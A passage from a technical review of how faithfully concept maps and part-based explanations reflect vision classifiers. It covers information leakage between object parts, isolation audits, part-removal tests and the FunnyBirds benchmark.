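The features at a bird's head can be informative about its wings because the network has carried information there from the wing's pixels, which is leakage. They can also be informative without leakage, because if birds with red heads often have red wings, the head alone is a good clue to the wing's colour.

Let $x_h$ and $x_w$ be the pixels of the head and the wing, and $\phi_h$ the feature vector at the head. The parts are correlated if

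$$P(\text{red wing} \mid x_h) \neq P(\text{red wing}),$$

which is a fact about birds and photographs. There is leakage if $\phi_h$ changes when $x_w$ changes and $x_h$ stays the same, which is a fact about the network. Painting the wing blue in one photograph would separate the two. Without leakage, the vector at the head stays exactly as it was, and a probe reading it would still predict a red wing.

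A classifier still relies on the head if the head's pixels are useful because they correlate with other parts of the bird, since the evidence comes from those pixels. With leakage, however, some of the evidence marked on the head comes from other pixels.

### Wing features that describe the head

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured leakage between the parts of an object in several vision transformers. (Metonymy is a figure of speech in which one thing stands for another connected with it.) They used the bird photographs of CUB and the human faces of CelebA, a collection labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing hat". An automatic method divided each object into parts, and the researchers computed a vector for each part in two ways:

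- With late masking, the whole photograph passes through the network, and the researchers then average the patch vectors inside the part's outline.
- With early masking, they block attention between parts in every layer, so the part's vector depends only on patches inside its outline.

Most concept activation maps resemble late masking, because they also come from vectors that the network computed with the whole photograph in view.

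Aniraj and colleagues trained a linear probe on each part's vectors to predict the attributes of all the parts. With late masking on DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, the wing vectors predicted head attributes almost as well as the head vectors did, and vice versa.

They summarise such results as part specificity:

$$\text{PS}_g = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}_g^+|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}_g^+} \text{mAP}_g^k \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}_g^-|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}_g^-} \text{mAP}_g^k .$$

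Here $g$ is a named part such as the head, $\mathcal{K}_g^+$ contains the discovered parts that match $g$, and $\mathcal{K}_g^-$ contains the others. The term $\text{mAP}_g^k$ measures how well the vector of part $k$ predicts the attributes of $g$, where 1 is perfect. A specificity near zero means that the probe predicts these attributes about equally well from any part's vector. The results for four of the networks are below.

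| Network | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

A low score with late masking could come from leakage or from correlated parts. Early masking makes leakage between the parts' vectors impossible, so any remaining similarity should reflect correlation. For human faces the difference is large, since wearing a hat is a poor predictor of smiling. For birds the correct part has only a small advantage even with early masking, probably because the colours of a bird's head and wings tend to be correlated.

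Aniraj and colleagues describe the increase as roughly threefold for birds and tenfold for faces. Threefold is generous for birds, where the ratio ranges from 1.2 for MAE to 3.7 for DINOv3. The two methods also represent parts differently, since late masking averages patch vectors and early masking uses a separate class token for each part. This could account for some of the difference in results, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for faces.

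Features that leak heavily can still be good for drawing outlines. SAM, the segmentation model that supplies HU-MCD's sharp borders, had a specificity of only 0.017 on birds with late masking. So a concept map that follows the edge of a bird's head is poor evidence that the features inside that edge describe only the head.

Part specificity requires each attribute to belong to a fixed part. For chest X-rays, where an abnormality can appear in different places, Aniraj and colleagues use the most predictive part overlap (MPPO):

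$$\text{MPPO}_a = \frac{\big|\{s \in S_a : M_{k_a^*}(s) \cap M_{g(a)}(s) \neq \emptyset\}\big|}{|S_a|}.$$

For each abnormality, the overlap score is the fraction of images showing it in which the area a radiologist marked shares at least one pixel with the most predictive part, meaning the part whose vector gives the highest score for that abnormality. For a network trained specifically on chest X-rays, the overlap score was 0.53 with late masking and 0.62 with early masking. With late masking, the most predictive part was therefore completely outside the marked area in almost half of the images.

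### Encoding each part alone

Probes show what information a vector contains but not whether a classifier uses it. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested this more directly in *Keeping Parts Honest*, which studies part-based classifiers. These models are designed to present each decision as evidence from individual parts or from patches that resemble prototypes, which are learned typical examples.

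The isolation audit runs each region that a classifier gives as its explanation through the network separately, with all other patches removed from the sequence, and then combines the regions' results by the classifier's own rule. If the evidence for each part came from that part, this would change little. The audit covered ProtoPNet, ProtoPFormer, ProtoViT, PDiscoFormer, a 2025 prototype method by Zhu and colleagues, and SOP, which already encodes its groups of features separately.

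They also measured leakage by changing pixels. Let $E_n$ be the evidence the classifier reports for region $n$ in the full photograph. Let $E_n^{\text{only}}$ be the evidence it reports for the same region when all the other regions are gone, and $E_n^{\text{without}}$ the evidence when region $n$ alone is gone. The two measures are

$$\text{conflation} = \frac{\sum_n \big|E_n - E_n^{\text{only}}\big|}{\sum_n |E_n|}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{\sum_n \big|E_n^{\text{without}}\big|}{\sum_n |E_n|}.$$

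Cross-part conflation is the share of the evidence that changes when the other regions are removed. A second measure is the share that remains when a region's own pixels are removed. In the face and body example, both are $(2.4 + 0.8)/8$, or 40 per cent.

The table gives the results on CUB in per cent. "Retrained" means that Tomczyk and colleagues adapted the last layers to isolated regions. For the last two columns, they replaced the removed pixels with the average colour.

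| Classifier | Original accuracy | Isolated | Retrained | Cross-part conflation | Retained evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 49.0 | 83.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 33.9 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 82.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 42.8 | 66.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 | 20.7 | 85.6 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 1.7 | 11.6 |

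Apart from SOP, the classifiers lost between 33 and 82 points of accuracy. In the examples that Tomczyk and colleagues picture, existing models keep 75 to 95 per cent of a part's evidence after masking. Over 200 test photographs, the averages for the five classifiers other than SOP range from 62 to 108 per cent, depending on whether average colour, blur or noise replaces the part. (A value above 100 means that the evidence grew.)

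Networks trained on whole photographs might do badly on fragments because fragments are unfamiliar. Tomczyk and colleagues checked that the procedure itself does not lower accuracy by passing the entire photograph through Zhu and colleagues' classifier as one isolated region, which gave exactly the published accuracy. With the classifier's explained regions merged into one, accuracy was 87.8 per cent, and it fell steadily as they divided the same area into more regions, reaching 56.5 per cent with five. But five compact chunks unrelated to the model's own parts caused a similar fall, to 64.3 per cent, which we would also expect if fragments were a problem in themselves.

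Tomczyk and colleagues warn against reading the accuracy lost under isolation as the share of the decision that leaks. PDiscoFormer, for example, lost 33 points, but retraining brought it back to within 4 points of its original accuracy. Its parts contain nearly enough information on their own, although the model couldn't use it with its original weights without the exchange between parts.

High retention shows that the evidence doesn't need the part's pixels, but those pixels could still be enough to produce it. ProtoViT keeps 82.5 per cent of a region's evidence without that region's pixels, but removing the other regions changes only 9.8 per cent. One reason is probably that its regions cover just 16 per cent of the photograph, so removing the others leaves most of the bird in view. Redundancy may also contribute, because if either the head or the rest of the bird is enough to produce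 the evidence at the head's location, removing just one of them changes nothing.

### A classifier built from isolated parts

Tomczyk and colleagues then built a classifier, IsoPartFormer, in which this kind of leakage can't occur. It finds six parts of the object without labels and passes each part's patches through a vision transformer separately. It also passes every pair of parts through the last few layers together, so evidence that depends on two parts has its own term. The logit of class $c$ is

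$$z_c = \sum_k z_c^{(k)} + \sum_{(u,v)} z_c^{(uv)}, \qquad z_c^{(k)} = s\,w_k\big(\cos(\bar f_k, P_{ck}) - 1\big).$$

Here $\bar f_k$ is the vector for part $k$, $P_{ck}$ is the learned prototype of that part for the class, $w_k$ is the part's share of the object's area, and $s$ is a learned scale. A perfect match contributes zero, and a worse match lowers the logit. The terms for pairs have the same form.

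On CUB the isolated model reached 91.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.6 per cent for a twin with the same parts and full attention. The twin is a control that differs only in whether information can move between parts. When a part's pixels were replaced by the average colour, the twin kept 86 per cent of the part's evidence and the isolated model kept 6 per cent. Both models' terms add up to the logit, but the experiment confirms that this completeness doesn't guarantee the right shares. The rank correlation between the contributions claimed for the parts and the actual effect of removing them was only 0.31 in the twin, compared with 0.90 in the isolated model.

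Tomczyk and colleagues showed the leakage by swapping parts between birds. In correctly classified images, they replaced the patches of one part with the same part from a bird of the runner-up species. In the isolated model, the swapped part favoured the donor's species in 65 per cent of cases and the original species in 3 per cent. In the twin, it favoured the donor's species in 11 per cent and the original species in 86 per cent. The twin's evidence at the swapped part therefore still came mostly from the surrounding bird.

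The guarantee is incomplete because the model uses the whole photograph to find the parts, so an edit outside a part can move that part's outline and change its evidence. When Tomczyk and colleagues recomputed the outlines after each removal, the correlation between claimed and actual effects fell from 0.93 to 0.62. However, the shapes of the outlines carry almost no information about the species. When all the parts were filled with the average colour, the isolated model's part terms identified 0.7 per cent of the birds, compared with 0.5 per cent for guessing. The twin's part terms identified 37.5 per cent.

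### When the head stands in for the wing

Saralajew and colleagues studied concept bottleneck models, which first predict named attributes, such as "curved beak", and then predict the class from those attributes. On CUB, these models usually learn 112 attributes for 200 species. The researchers varied how much of the photograph each attribute score could depend on, then trained a linear probe to predict the species from the scores alone. Their most local networks, called BagNets, compute each feature from a small, fixed-size square of the photograph.

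| Network | Square seen by each feature | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

For comparison, a classifier given the human annotations for each photograph identified the species 37.5 per cent of the time. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ResNet-50's attribute scores comes from beyond a local patch. The result fits leakage well, but a BagNet differs from a ResNet-50 in more than its receptive field, and a 9-pixel square is too small to show the shape of a beak. The researchers accept both points and don't treat the differences as an exact measurement.

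Each BagNet-33 score comes from one known square of the photograph, so the model also allows a test of correlation without long-range leakage. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether each attribute's highest score fell within about 34 pixels of the right part, in photographs resized to 224 by 224 pixels. It did in 80 per cent of cases for attributes of the head, 21 per cent for the wing, 18 per cent for the body and 1 per cent for the tail. The model mostly predicted the attributes of other parts from the head.

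The training labels explain this. The usual version of CUB gives every photograph of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote, even when the part isn't visible. A model that can identify the species from the head can therefore get every label right, including "yellow wing" for a bird whose wing is hidden. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59 per cent for the head, 46 per cent for the body and 39 per cent for the wing. So local features limit where the evidence can come from, but the labels influence which evidence the model learns to use.

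In the BagNet model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the part that an attribute names lowered the score by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than blurring a random area. The drop was much larger for attributes of the head (0.755) than for attributes of other parts (0.135).

The researchers ran the same test on a concept embedding model (CEM), a common variant that also stores a longer vector for each attribute. Removing the part lowered CEM's attribute scores, which run from 0 to 1, by only 0.034, or 0.017 more than removing a random area. But it changed the predicted species in 19 per cent of cases. CEM classifies from the longer vectors, so its decision can use information that the scores don't contain. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the previous model's, which are on a different scale.

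*CBM-Bench* compared heatmaps of attribute scores with human outlines. It used the share of positive heatmap intensity that falls inside the right part:

$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{part}} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)},$$

where $A^+(p)$ is the positive intensity at pixel $p$. Most of the models predicted more than 95 per cent of the attributes correctly, but this share was only around 40 per cent on CUB, 16 per cent on PartImageNet and 5 per cent on Pascal-Part. Small parts make a low share more likely, and the result depends strongly on the heatmap method. For the basic model on CUB, it was 28 per cent with one method and 65 per cent with another. The low shares are a warning sign, but they can't tell us how much evidence comes from outside a part.

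### Autoencoder items that are active in the wrong place

The evidence closest to post-hoc concept maps comes from sparse autoencoders. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) trained one for each layer of a CLIP vision transformer, using 500 million image patches. To interpret a dictionary item, they trace its activation back through the network with a heatmap method and mark the input patches that contributed to it. The usual method is to look at the patches where the item is most active.

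The place where an item is most active can be far from the evidence that activates it. An item named "despair" was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but the traced evidence was on spilled pills, and the item also needed a frowning face. Another item seemed to stand for an open mouth but also required the eyes and nose, so it was named "roaring face".

Han and colleagues checked the traced patches by starting from a blank image and inserting patches of the photograph in order of importance. The item's activation recovered faster when they ranked patches by the tracing method than by the item's own activity. This held even for items active in the expected place, although the difference was smaller.

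They also inspected the first 100 items in each layer by hand and counted those that were active in a different place from their evidence. Such items were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14 per cent. They acknowledge that the count is subjective. It probably also misses the kind of leakage that matters most for faces and bodies, because an item that is active on a dog's face but gets a third of its evidence from the chest would look roughly right to someone comparing two heatmaps.

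*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) likewise links dictionary items to pixel evidence, and extends this to items read from the class token, which has no location in the photograph.

### Context as legitimate evidence

Context can help a classifier. A dark spot surrounded by golden fur is more likely to be an eye if there is a nose below it, and a blurry head is easier to recognise on top of a dog's body. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) makes a related argument about "leakage", which is information in a concept's representation that is irrelevant to the concept, wherever in the image it came from. The paper argues that some leakage is benign and often necessary, because a list of concepts rarely covers everything a task requires.

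Experiments by Aniraj and colleagues support the view that context is useful. They compared an ordinary attribute classifier with one whose parts were strictly isolated. Isolation lowered the average precision from 72.0 to 63.5 per cent on human faces, but only from 34.7 to 34.2 per cent on birds. Adding the two classifiers' scores gave 73.9 per cent on faces and 36.3 per cent on birds, better than either classifier alone.

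This is a convincing defence of the classifier, but it doesn't justify the claim that the classifier relies on the face. If the body helps the network interpret the face, the evidence comes from both parts, and a map that marks only the face omits the body. How much this matters depends on where the context comes from. A classifier can use the eyes and nose to interpret a mouth, as in the "roaring face" item, and still be relying on the face, but not if the item also needs the dog's legs.

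IsoPartFormer's terms for pairs of parts are one way to use context openly. Tomczyk and colleagues also trained a version in which the two parts in a pair could not exchange information through attention. Both versions reached 91.8 per cent accuracy on CUB. For these birds, considering two parts side by side was apparently enough, without letting one change how the network processes the other.

### What carries over to post-hoc maps

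A part-based classifier's designers claim that the evidence for each part comes from that part alone, so a collapse in accuracy when parts are isolated refutes their claim. There is no such claim about an ordinary classifier, which may combine face and body in any way, so losing accuracy under isolation would not be a fault. The accuracy figures therefore don't apply to post-hoc explanations, but the doubt about whether evidence is local still does, because it concerns the underlying networks rather than the part-based layers on top.

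Leakage between parts of an image is clearest in transformers. Aniraj and colleagues measured it in DINOv2 and CLIP, the networks on which researchers train most vision autoencoders, without changing the networks' weights. A "dog's face" concept derived from these networks' patch vectors could easily include information about the body.

There is less evidence about ResNet-50, on which Vielhaben and colleagues, Grobrügge and colleagues and others tested their methods. Neither Aniraj and colleagues nor Tomczyk and colleagues audited a purely convolutional network. The comparison of models from ResNet-50 to the BagNets suggests that distant pixels matter in ResNet-50 too, but it tested scores trained on labelled attributes. Pixels near the centre of a vector's receptive field have more routes to that vector, so leakage into a retriever's "head" features seems more likely from its neck than from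 its tail.

Leaked information matters here only if it affects the decision. The probes of Aniraj and colleagues can use anything in a vector, whereas the last layer of a classifier that ends by averaging uses only the component along its weights $w$. The leaked part of the vector could be at right angles to $w$, and it would then distort an activation map without changing the relevance map. The retained evidence that Tomczyk and colleagues measured is more worrying because it does affect the decision.

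ICE, MCD and *ConceptScope* mark a concept at the position of its feature vector, which assumes that the information in the vector comes from that part of the image. CRAFT and DRSA don't need this assumption because they trace a concept back to the input, much as Han and colleagues do, but their maps can still be wrong if the tracing is inaccurate.

The finding that the head stands in for the wing carries over least to unsupervised methods, because it depends on someone labelling photographs "yellow wing" and training a model to match. If an unsupervised method produced a map highlighting the head, a researcher would name the concept "head" and be right. The problem could return with TCAV, because a probe trained on labelled photographs can succeed by detecting whatever appears alongside the part.

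Researchers can run the pixel test on an ordinary classifier. For a network that ends by averaging, they can add up what all the face's locations contribute to the logit, which avoids dividing credit between overlapping concepts. They can compute this sum for the full photograph, with only the face hidden, and with everything except the face hidden. If the sum nearly vanishes when the face is hidden and hardly changes when everything else is hidden, the evidence marked on the face comes from the face in that photograph. If the sum remains substantial when the face is hidden, that would suggest leakage, provided that the pixels used to cover the face don't produce evidence of their own.

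## What happens when a part is removed

An explanation that credits a retriever's head with 2.0 of a logit of 3.1 predicts a logit of about 1.1 once the head is hidden, and a part intervention can test that. If $f(x)$ is the logit for photograph $x$, and $x_{\setminus p}$ is the same photograph without part $p$, the measured effect of the part is

$$\Delta_p = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p}).$$

A faithful explanation should give the part a relevance close to $\Delta_p$. Many published tests check only whether the explanation ranks the parts correctly. If the measured effects are 0.3 for the head and 0.2 for the body, an explanation that gives them relevances of 2.0 and 1.1 passes such a test, although both values are far too high.

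The prediction also assumes that removing the head leaves all the other contributions unchanged. This assumption fails if the features on the dog's back contain information from the head, or if the network processes a body differently when the head is missing. A mismatch between the prediction and the result is therefore evidence against the stated relevance, but the cause could be the decomposition, leakage of head information into other features, or the way the researcher removed the head.

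### When the face or the body is enough

Even a perfect removal can mislead if the parts are redundant. Suppose a classifier outputs "golden retriever" whenever the dog's face or body is visible. Let the value $v$ be 1 if it outputs this label and 0 if it doesn't. Then $v$ is 1 for the face alone, the body alone or both, and 0 for neither. Hiding just one of the two parts leaves $v$ at 1 because the other is enough. A researcher who tests one part at a time would therefore give both an importance of zero, even though the classifier uses nothing else.

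Shapley values avoid this by averaging over every order in which the parts could be added. If the face comes first, it raises $v$ from 0 to 1, and if it comes second, $v$ is already 1. Its Shapley value is therefore

$$s_{\text{face}} = \tfrac12\big[v(\text{face}) - v(\text{neither})\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{body})\big] = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12.$$

The body gets the other half. This is a better summary than two zeros, but very different classifiers also get two halves:

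| How the classifier combines the parts | Face alone | Body alone | Both | Loss without the face | Shapley value of the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Each part adds half | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Both parts are necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

To tell them apart, we need to run the classifier on all four versions of the photograph. The quantity $v(\text{both}) - v(\text{face}) - v(\text{body}) + v(\text{neither})$ is −1, 0 and 1 in the three rows. The number of runs doubles with each added part, so five parts require 32.

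The classifier in the first row uses the face but doesn't need it in a full-length photograph. We can see that it uses the face by hiding the body first, because hiding the face then changes the answer. In general, a change in the logit after removing a part is evidence that the classifier uses that part, and a change in the predicted class is evidence that it needs the part. Showing a part on its own tests whether that part is sufficient.

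### Deleting and inserting concepts

Tests of concept-based methods usually remove several concepts in succession. The deletion test starts with the full photograph and hides the concepts in order of relevance, beginning with the most relevant. The insertion test starts with a fully hidden photograph and reveals the concepts in the same order. If the explanation ranks the concepts correctly, the classifier's accuracy should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

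Running both tests helps detect redundancy. For the classifier that accepts either the face or the body, the successive values of $v$ are 1, 1, 0 under deletion and 0, 1, 1 under insertion. Deletion would also give 1, 1, 0 if the explanation had ranked an irrelevant concept first and the only important one second, but insertion would then give 0, 0, 1.

Grobrügge and colleagues used both tests to evaluate HU-MCD on a ResNet-50. They took 500 ImageNet validation photographs, 50 from each of the ten classes in the MCD comparison. After SAM divided each photograph into segments, they assigned each segment to its strongest concept and left out segments that belonged mainly to the unnamed remainder. A concept's importance in a photograph was the average relevance of its segments. They deleted or inserted only concepts present in at least 75 per cent of the images, and plotted accuracy against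 the fraction of hidden pixels.

HU-MCD did better than MCD and ACE in both tests. Insertion was the harder test, and ACE's accuracy on it was close to random guessing. HU-MCD's lead over MCD was also smaller on insertion, with accuracy either higher or about the same. Grobrügge and colleagues conclude that the importance scores faithfully represent the model's reasoning.

The results support the claim that the regions HU-MCD ranks highly matter to the classifier. However, the test doesn't separate the effect of how a method outlines regions from the effect of how it scores their relevance. HU-MCD's SAM segments follow the edges of objects, so hiding a few can remove a dog quite cleanly, while MCD's coarser regions may leave pieces of it behind. HU-MCD could therefore do better in the test even if its relevance scores were no better than MCD's. Deleting the same SAM segments in random order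 would show how much the ranking contributes.

These curves measure which concepts are necessary for the classifier's prediction, because accuracy changes only when the predicted class does. They provide little information about any single concept after the first, since each later one is removed from a photograph that is already missing others. The same applies to MCD's concept-flipping curves.

In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues removed concepts both one at a time and cumulatively. Their method, ABC, cuts patches out of photographs where the network's feature maps are active, then applies NMF to the patches' features. They compared it with CRAFT on 5,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. For each concept, they set the pixels in the top 5 per cent of its map to zero and measured the class's logit. With both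 methods, the top-ranked concept caused the largest average drop when removed alone, and the drops for the others roughly followed their estimated importance.

This method is closer to testing a prediction, because it measures each concept's effect on the logit separately and so can detect a concept that the classifier uses but does not need. The fixed cut-off also makes the removed areas similar in size. But 5 per cent of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph is only about 2,500 pixels, much less than the body of a dog that fills the frame. A body concept could therefore have a small measured effect because most of the body is still visible.

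### What to put in place of the part

A photograph can't have missing pixels, so for most classifiers a researcher has to put something where the part was. A black or grey patch is the simplest choice, but few training photographs contain one, and the classifier may react to the patch itself. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes this systematic distortion, called missingness bias, in medical scans. Masking regions that weren't critical to the diagnosis shifted the predictions towards "healthy", even when the tumour was still visible. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples in which convolutional networks classified a partly masked corgi as a doormat and a partly masked panda as a soccer ball. If a grey patch over a retriever's face lowers the "retriever" logit by 3, the patch itself may cause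 some of that drop, in addition to the loss of the face.

Blurring looks less artificial but removes less. As *Hide and Seek* (2026) notes, blur destroys fine detail while mostly preserving a region's average colour. A blurred golden face is still golden, so the test would understate the face's contribution if the classifier relies on colour. The paper also uses a fill that changes only the hue. Blur mainly removes the arrangement of eyes and nose, while a hue shift mainly removes the colour, so comparing the two could help show which aspects of the face the classifier uses.

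Inpainting replaces the part with plausible content, often using a generative model. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends it because the results look more like real photographs. But a model filling in a dog's missing head may well paint another head, and Grobrügge and colleagues warn that inpainting can bring back the hidden information. If the model paints fur or grass instead, it may give the classifier new evidence.

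Even if the fill is neutral, a mask's shape alone can carry information about the class, as *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows. If the removed pixels all have one reserved value, a classifier can reconstruct the mask exactly. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found the effect in classes with distinctive outlines, such as sunglasses and obelisks. Covering the object in black or grey reduced accuracy much less than layer masking did. Layer masking, which HU-MCD adapts, discards hidden values inside the network.

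A grey patch that exactly covers a retriever's head is still recognisable as the outline of a dog's head. A rectangle would hide the outline, but it would also cover some of the chest and the lawn. With a vision transformer, researchers can instead drop the image patches containing the head. *Token-Based Detection* argues that this avoids missingness bias. However, the remaining patches keep their position codes, so the network could in principle still infer the shape of the gap.

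The shape of a map can also affect its score in a removal test. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) examined ROAD, a test designed to reduce such problems. In most comparisons, blurring the heatmaps or making them coarser lowered the average accuracy after removal, even though neither change added information about the classifier. Removal tests rate a map higher when accuracy falls further, so a blocky concept map might score better than a detailed one for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

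No fill solves all of these problems, but a researcher can try several and also hide other areas of the same size, as in the occlusion tests on CUB. If, with every fill, hiding the face lowers the logit much more than hiding other areas does, the difference is unlikely to come from one kind of artefact.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids holes by generating its own pictures. A program draws a neutral bird's body and adds one of 4 kinds of beak, 3 of eyes, 6 of wings, 4 of feet and 9 of tail. To remove a wing, the program redraws the scene without it, so whatever was behind the wing becomes visible. Of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts, 50 were chosen at random to serve as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4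 per cent of the test images correctly.

The training images also include incomplete birds. In half of the images, the program removes between zero and five parts at random. The remaining parts may match several species, so training counts every species that has all of them as correct. Images of birds without a beak are therefore similar to images the classifier was trained on.

In the single-deletion test, Hesse and colleagues add up a heatmap's values within each part, remove each part in turn and compare the sums with the resulting drops in the logit. The score is

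$$\text{SD} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n,$$

where $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation between the five sums and the five drops in image $n$. A score of 1 means that the order is always right, 0.5 means no correlation on average, and 0 means that the order is always reversed. There are also tests of completeness, such as whether the prediction survives when only the parts marked as important remain, and of contrastivity, which is whether explanations for different species highlight the parts that belong to each.

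In a further test, this one of the classifier itself, background objects are removed one at a time. The score is the share of objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5 per cent. Every classifier scored at least 0.99 except one, which scored 0.87. High scores are unsurprising because the background objects were random and carried no information about the species.

Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of network and explanation method, and the table gives the single-deletion scores for 17 of them. Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient compute heatmaps from gradients, Grad-CAM combines a layer's feature maps, and RISE hides random regions. Rollout and Chefer LRP trace information through a transformer.

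| Explanation method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients, signs removed | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Rollout | – | – | 0.76 |
| Chefer LRP | – | – | 0.74 |

Three more combinations use LIME, which marks pixels only as important or unimportant. The single-deletion score isn't defined for LIME, so its zeros in the original results don't mean that it gets the order wrong. The last four are classifiers with built-in explanations: BagNet (0.76), B-cos (0.69), X-DNN (0.60) and ProtoPNet (0.24, since corrected). BagNet had the best average over completeness, single deletion and contrastivity (0.90), followed by Grad-CAM on VGG16 and Chefer LRP (0.86).

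The single-deletion scores are higher than the rank correlations they represent. The best score on ResNet-50, 0.59, corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.18, and the best score overall, 0.79, corresponds to 0.58. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the methods often find the important areas but are unreliable about their relative importance. They add that a heatmap may be too crude a description of the model.

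Redundancy may be another reason. Each species has 21 possible neighbours that differ from it in a single part (3 other beaks, 2 other pairs of eyes, 5 other wings, 3 other feet and 8 other tails). With 49 other species among the remaining 2,591 combinations, we would expect only about 0.4 of these neighbours to be in the collection. When one part is removed, the other four therefore still identify the species in more than nine out of ten cases. An ideal classifier would rarely need any single part, so the drops in the logit that the test ranks may be small. The test measures how much the classifier uses each part, assuming that the parts contribute separately, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

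### What FunnyBirds leaves out

FunnyBirds can't test whether an explanation separates an animal's face from its body. The program never removes the body, because the other parts would be left floating. All species also have the same neutral body, so it doesn't help a classifier tell them apart, and classifiers do no better than guessing when the other five parts are gone. FunnyBirds has no single face part, since the beak and the eyes are separate. A researcher could remove the beak and eyes together and compare the effect with that of removing the wings, feet and tail, but this still wouldn't test the body.

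The single-deletion score compares only the five removable parts, so it also ignores anything a heatmap marks on the body. An explanation could place most of its credit on the neutral body and still get a perfect score, as long as it ranked the other parts correctly. We would most want to detect this kind of error in a "face" map that really covers the whole animal.

None of the 24 combinations includes a method that extracts concepts from a trained classifier. The closest is ProtoPNet, and its low score was largely due to a programming error. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) report in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* that correcting the published code raised its single-deletion score from 0.24 to 0.75. The original evaluation also drew a box around each matching region, which could cover almost the whole bird. Replacing the boxes with similarity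 maps raised the score further to 0.83. The classifier and its prototypes were the same in both cases, so the way a researcher displays an explanation can noticeably change how faithful it appears. Concept maps have the same problem, because the area they cover depends on the cut-off.

Later work has mostly used FunnyBirds to evaluate other kinds of explanation. *OMENN* (2024) tested a new heatmap method on the VGG16 and transformer models that Hesse and colleagues had trained. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) used the exact outlines of the parts to check whether each prototype consistently refers to the same part. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and the silhouettes' contours into time series. Without colour, only 47 of the species could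 be told apart. Across the silhouettes, the time series and a set of tabular data, they found significant limitations in the nine explanation methods they tested.

### Familiar gaps in real photographs

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, who created FunnyBirds, also adapted the idea to ImageNet in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024). They divided each photograph into a grid of patches and continued training existing classifiers with one random patch blanked out in half of the images. They then removed patches one at a time and compared each drop in the logit with the heatmap's total for that patch.

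The extra training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on intact photographs slightly, from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent. With the patch whose loss hurt accuracy most removed, accuracy rose from 41.9 to 54.0 per cent. The extra training therefore reduced the loss from removing this patch from 34 to 23 percentage points. The unfamiliar gap probably caused some of the original loss.

But the network may also have learned to make better use of the remaining patches. A post-hoc explanation must therefore either test the original classifier on unfamiliar images or test a slightly different classifier that is familiar with them. Hesse and colleagues report that the learned features barely changed, which makes the second option more acceptable. A small change could still matter, though, when measuring how much redundancy the original classifier had.

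They also place the patches at random, which guarantees that a gap's position carries no information about the class. They point out that masks based on the image's content have no such guarantee. A mask over a dog's face is always based on content, because its position and shape depend on the dog. A researcher could train the classifier with randomly placed gaps of many shapes, so that a face-shaped gap resembles gaps in the training images, but its outline could still reveal information about the class.

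The ImageNet test removes only single patches, never combinations. Hesse and colleagues defend this by arguing that any explanation has to simplify the model and that no single degree of simplification is correct. Removing single patches is reasonable for comparing heatmaps, which give each region a single number, but it is less suitable for deciding whether a classifier uses a dog's face, because the face and body may each be enough for the classifier to recognize the dog.

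### Removing a concept from the features

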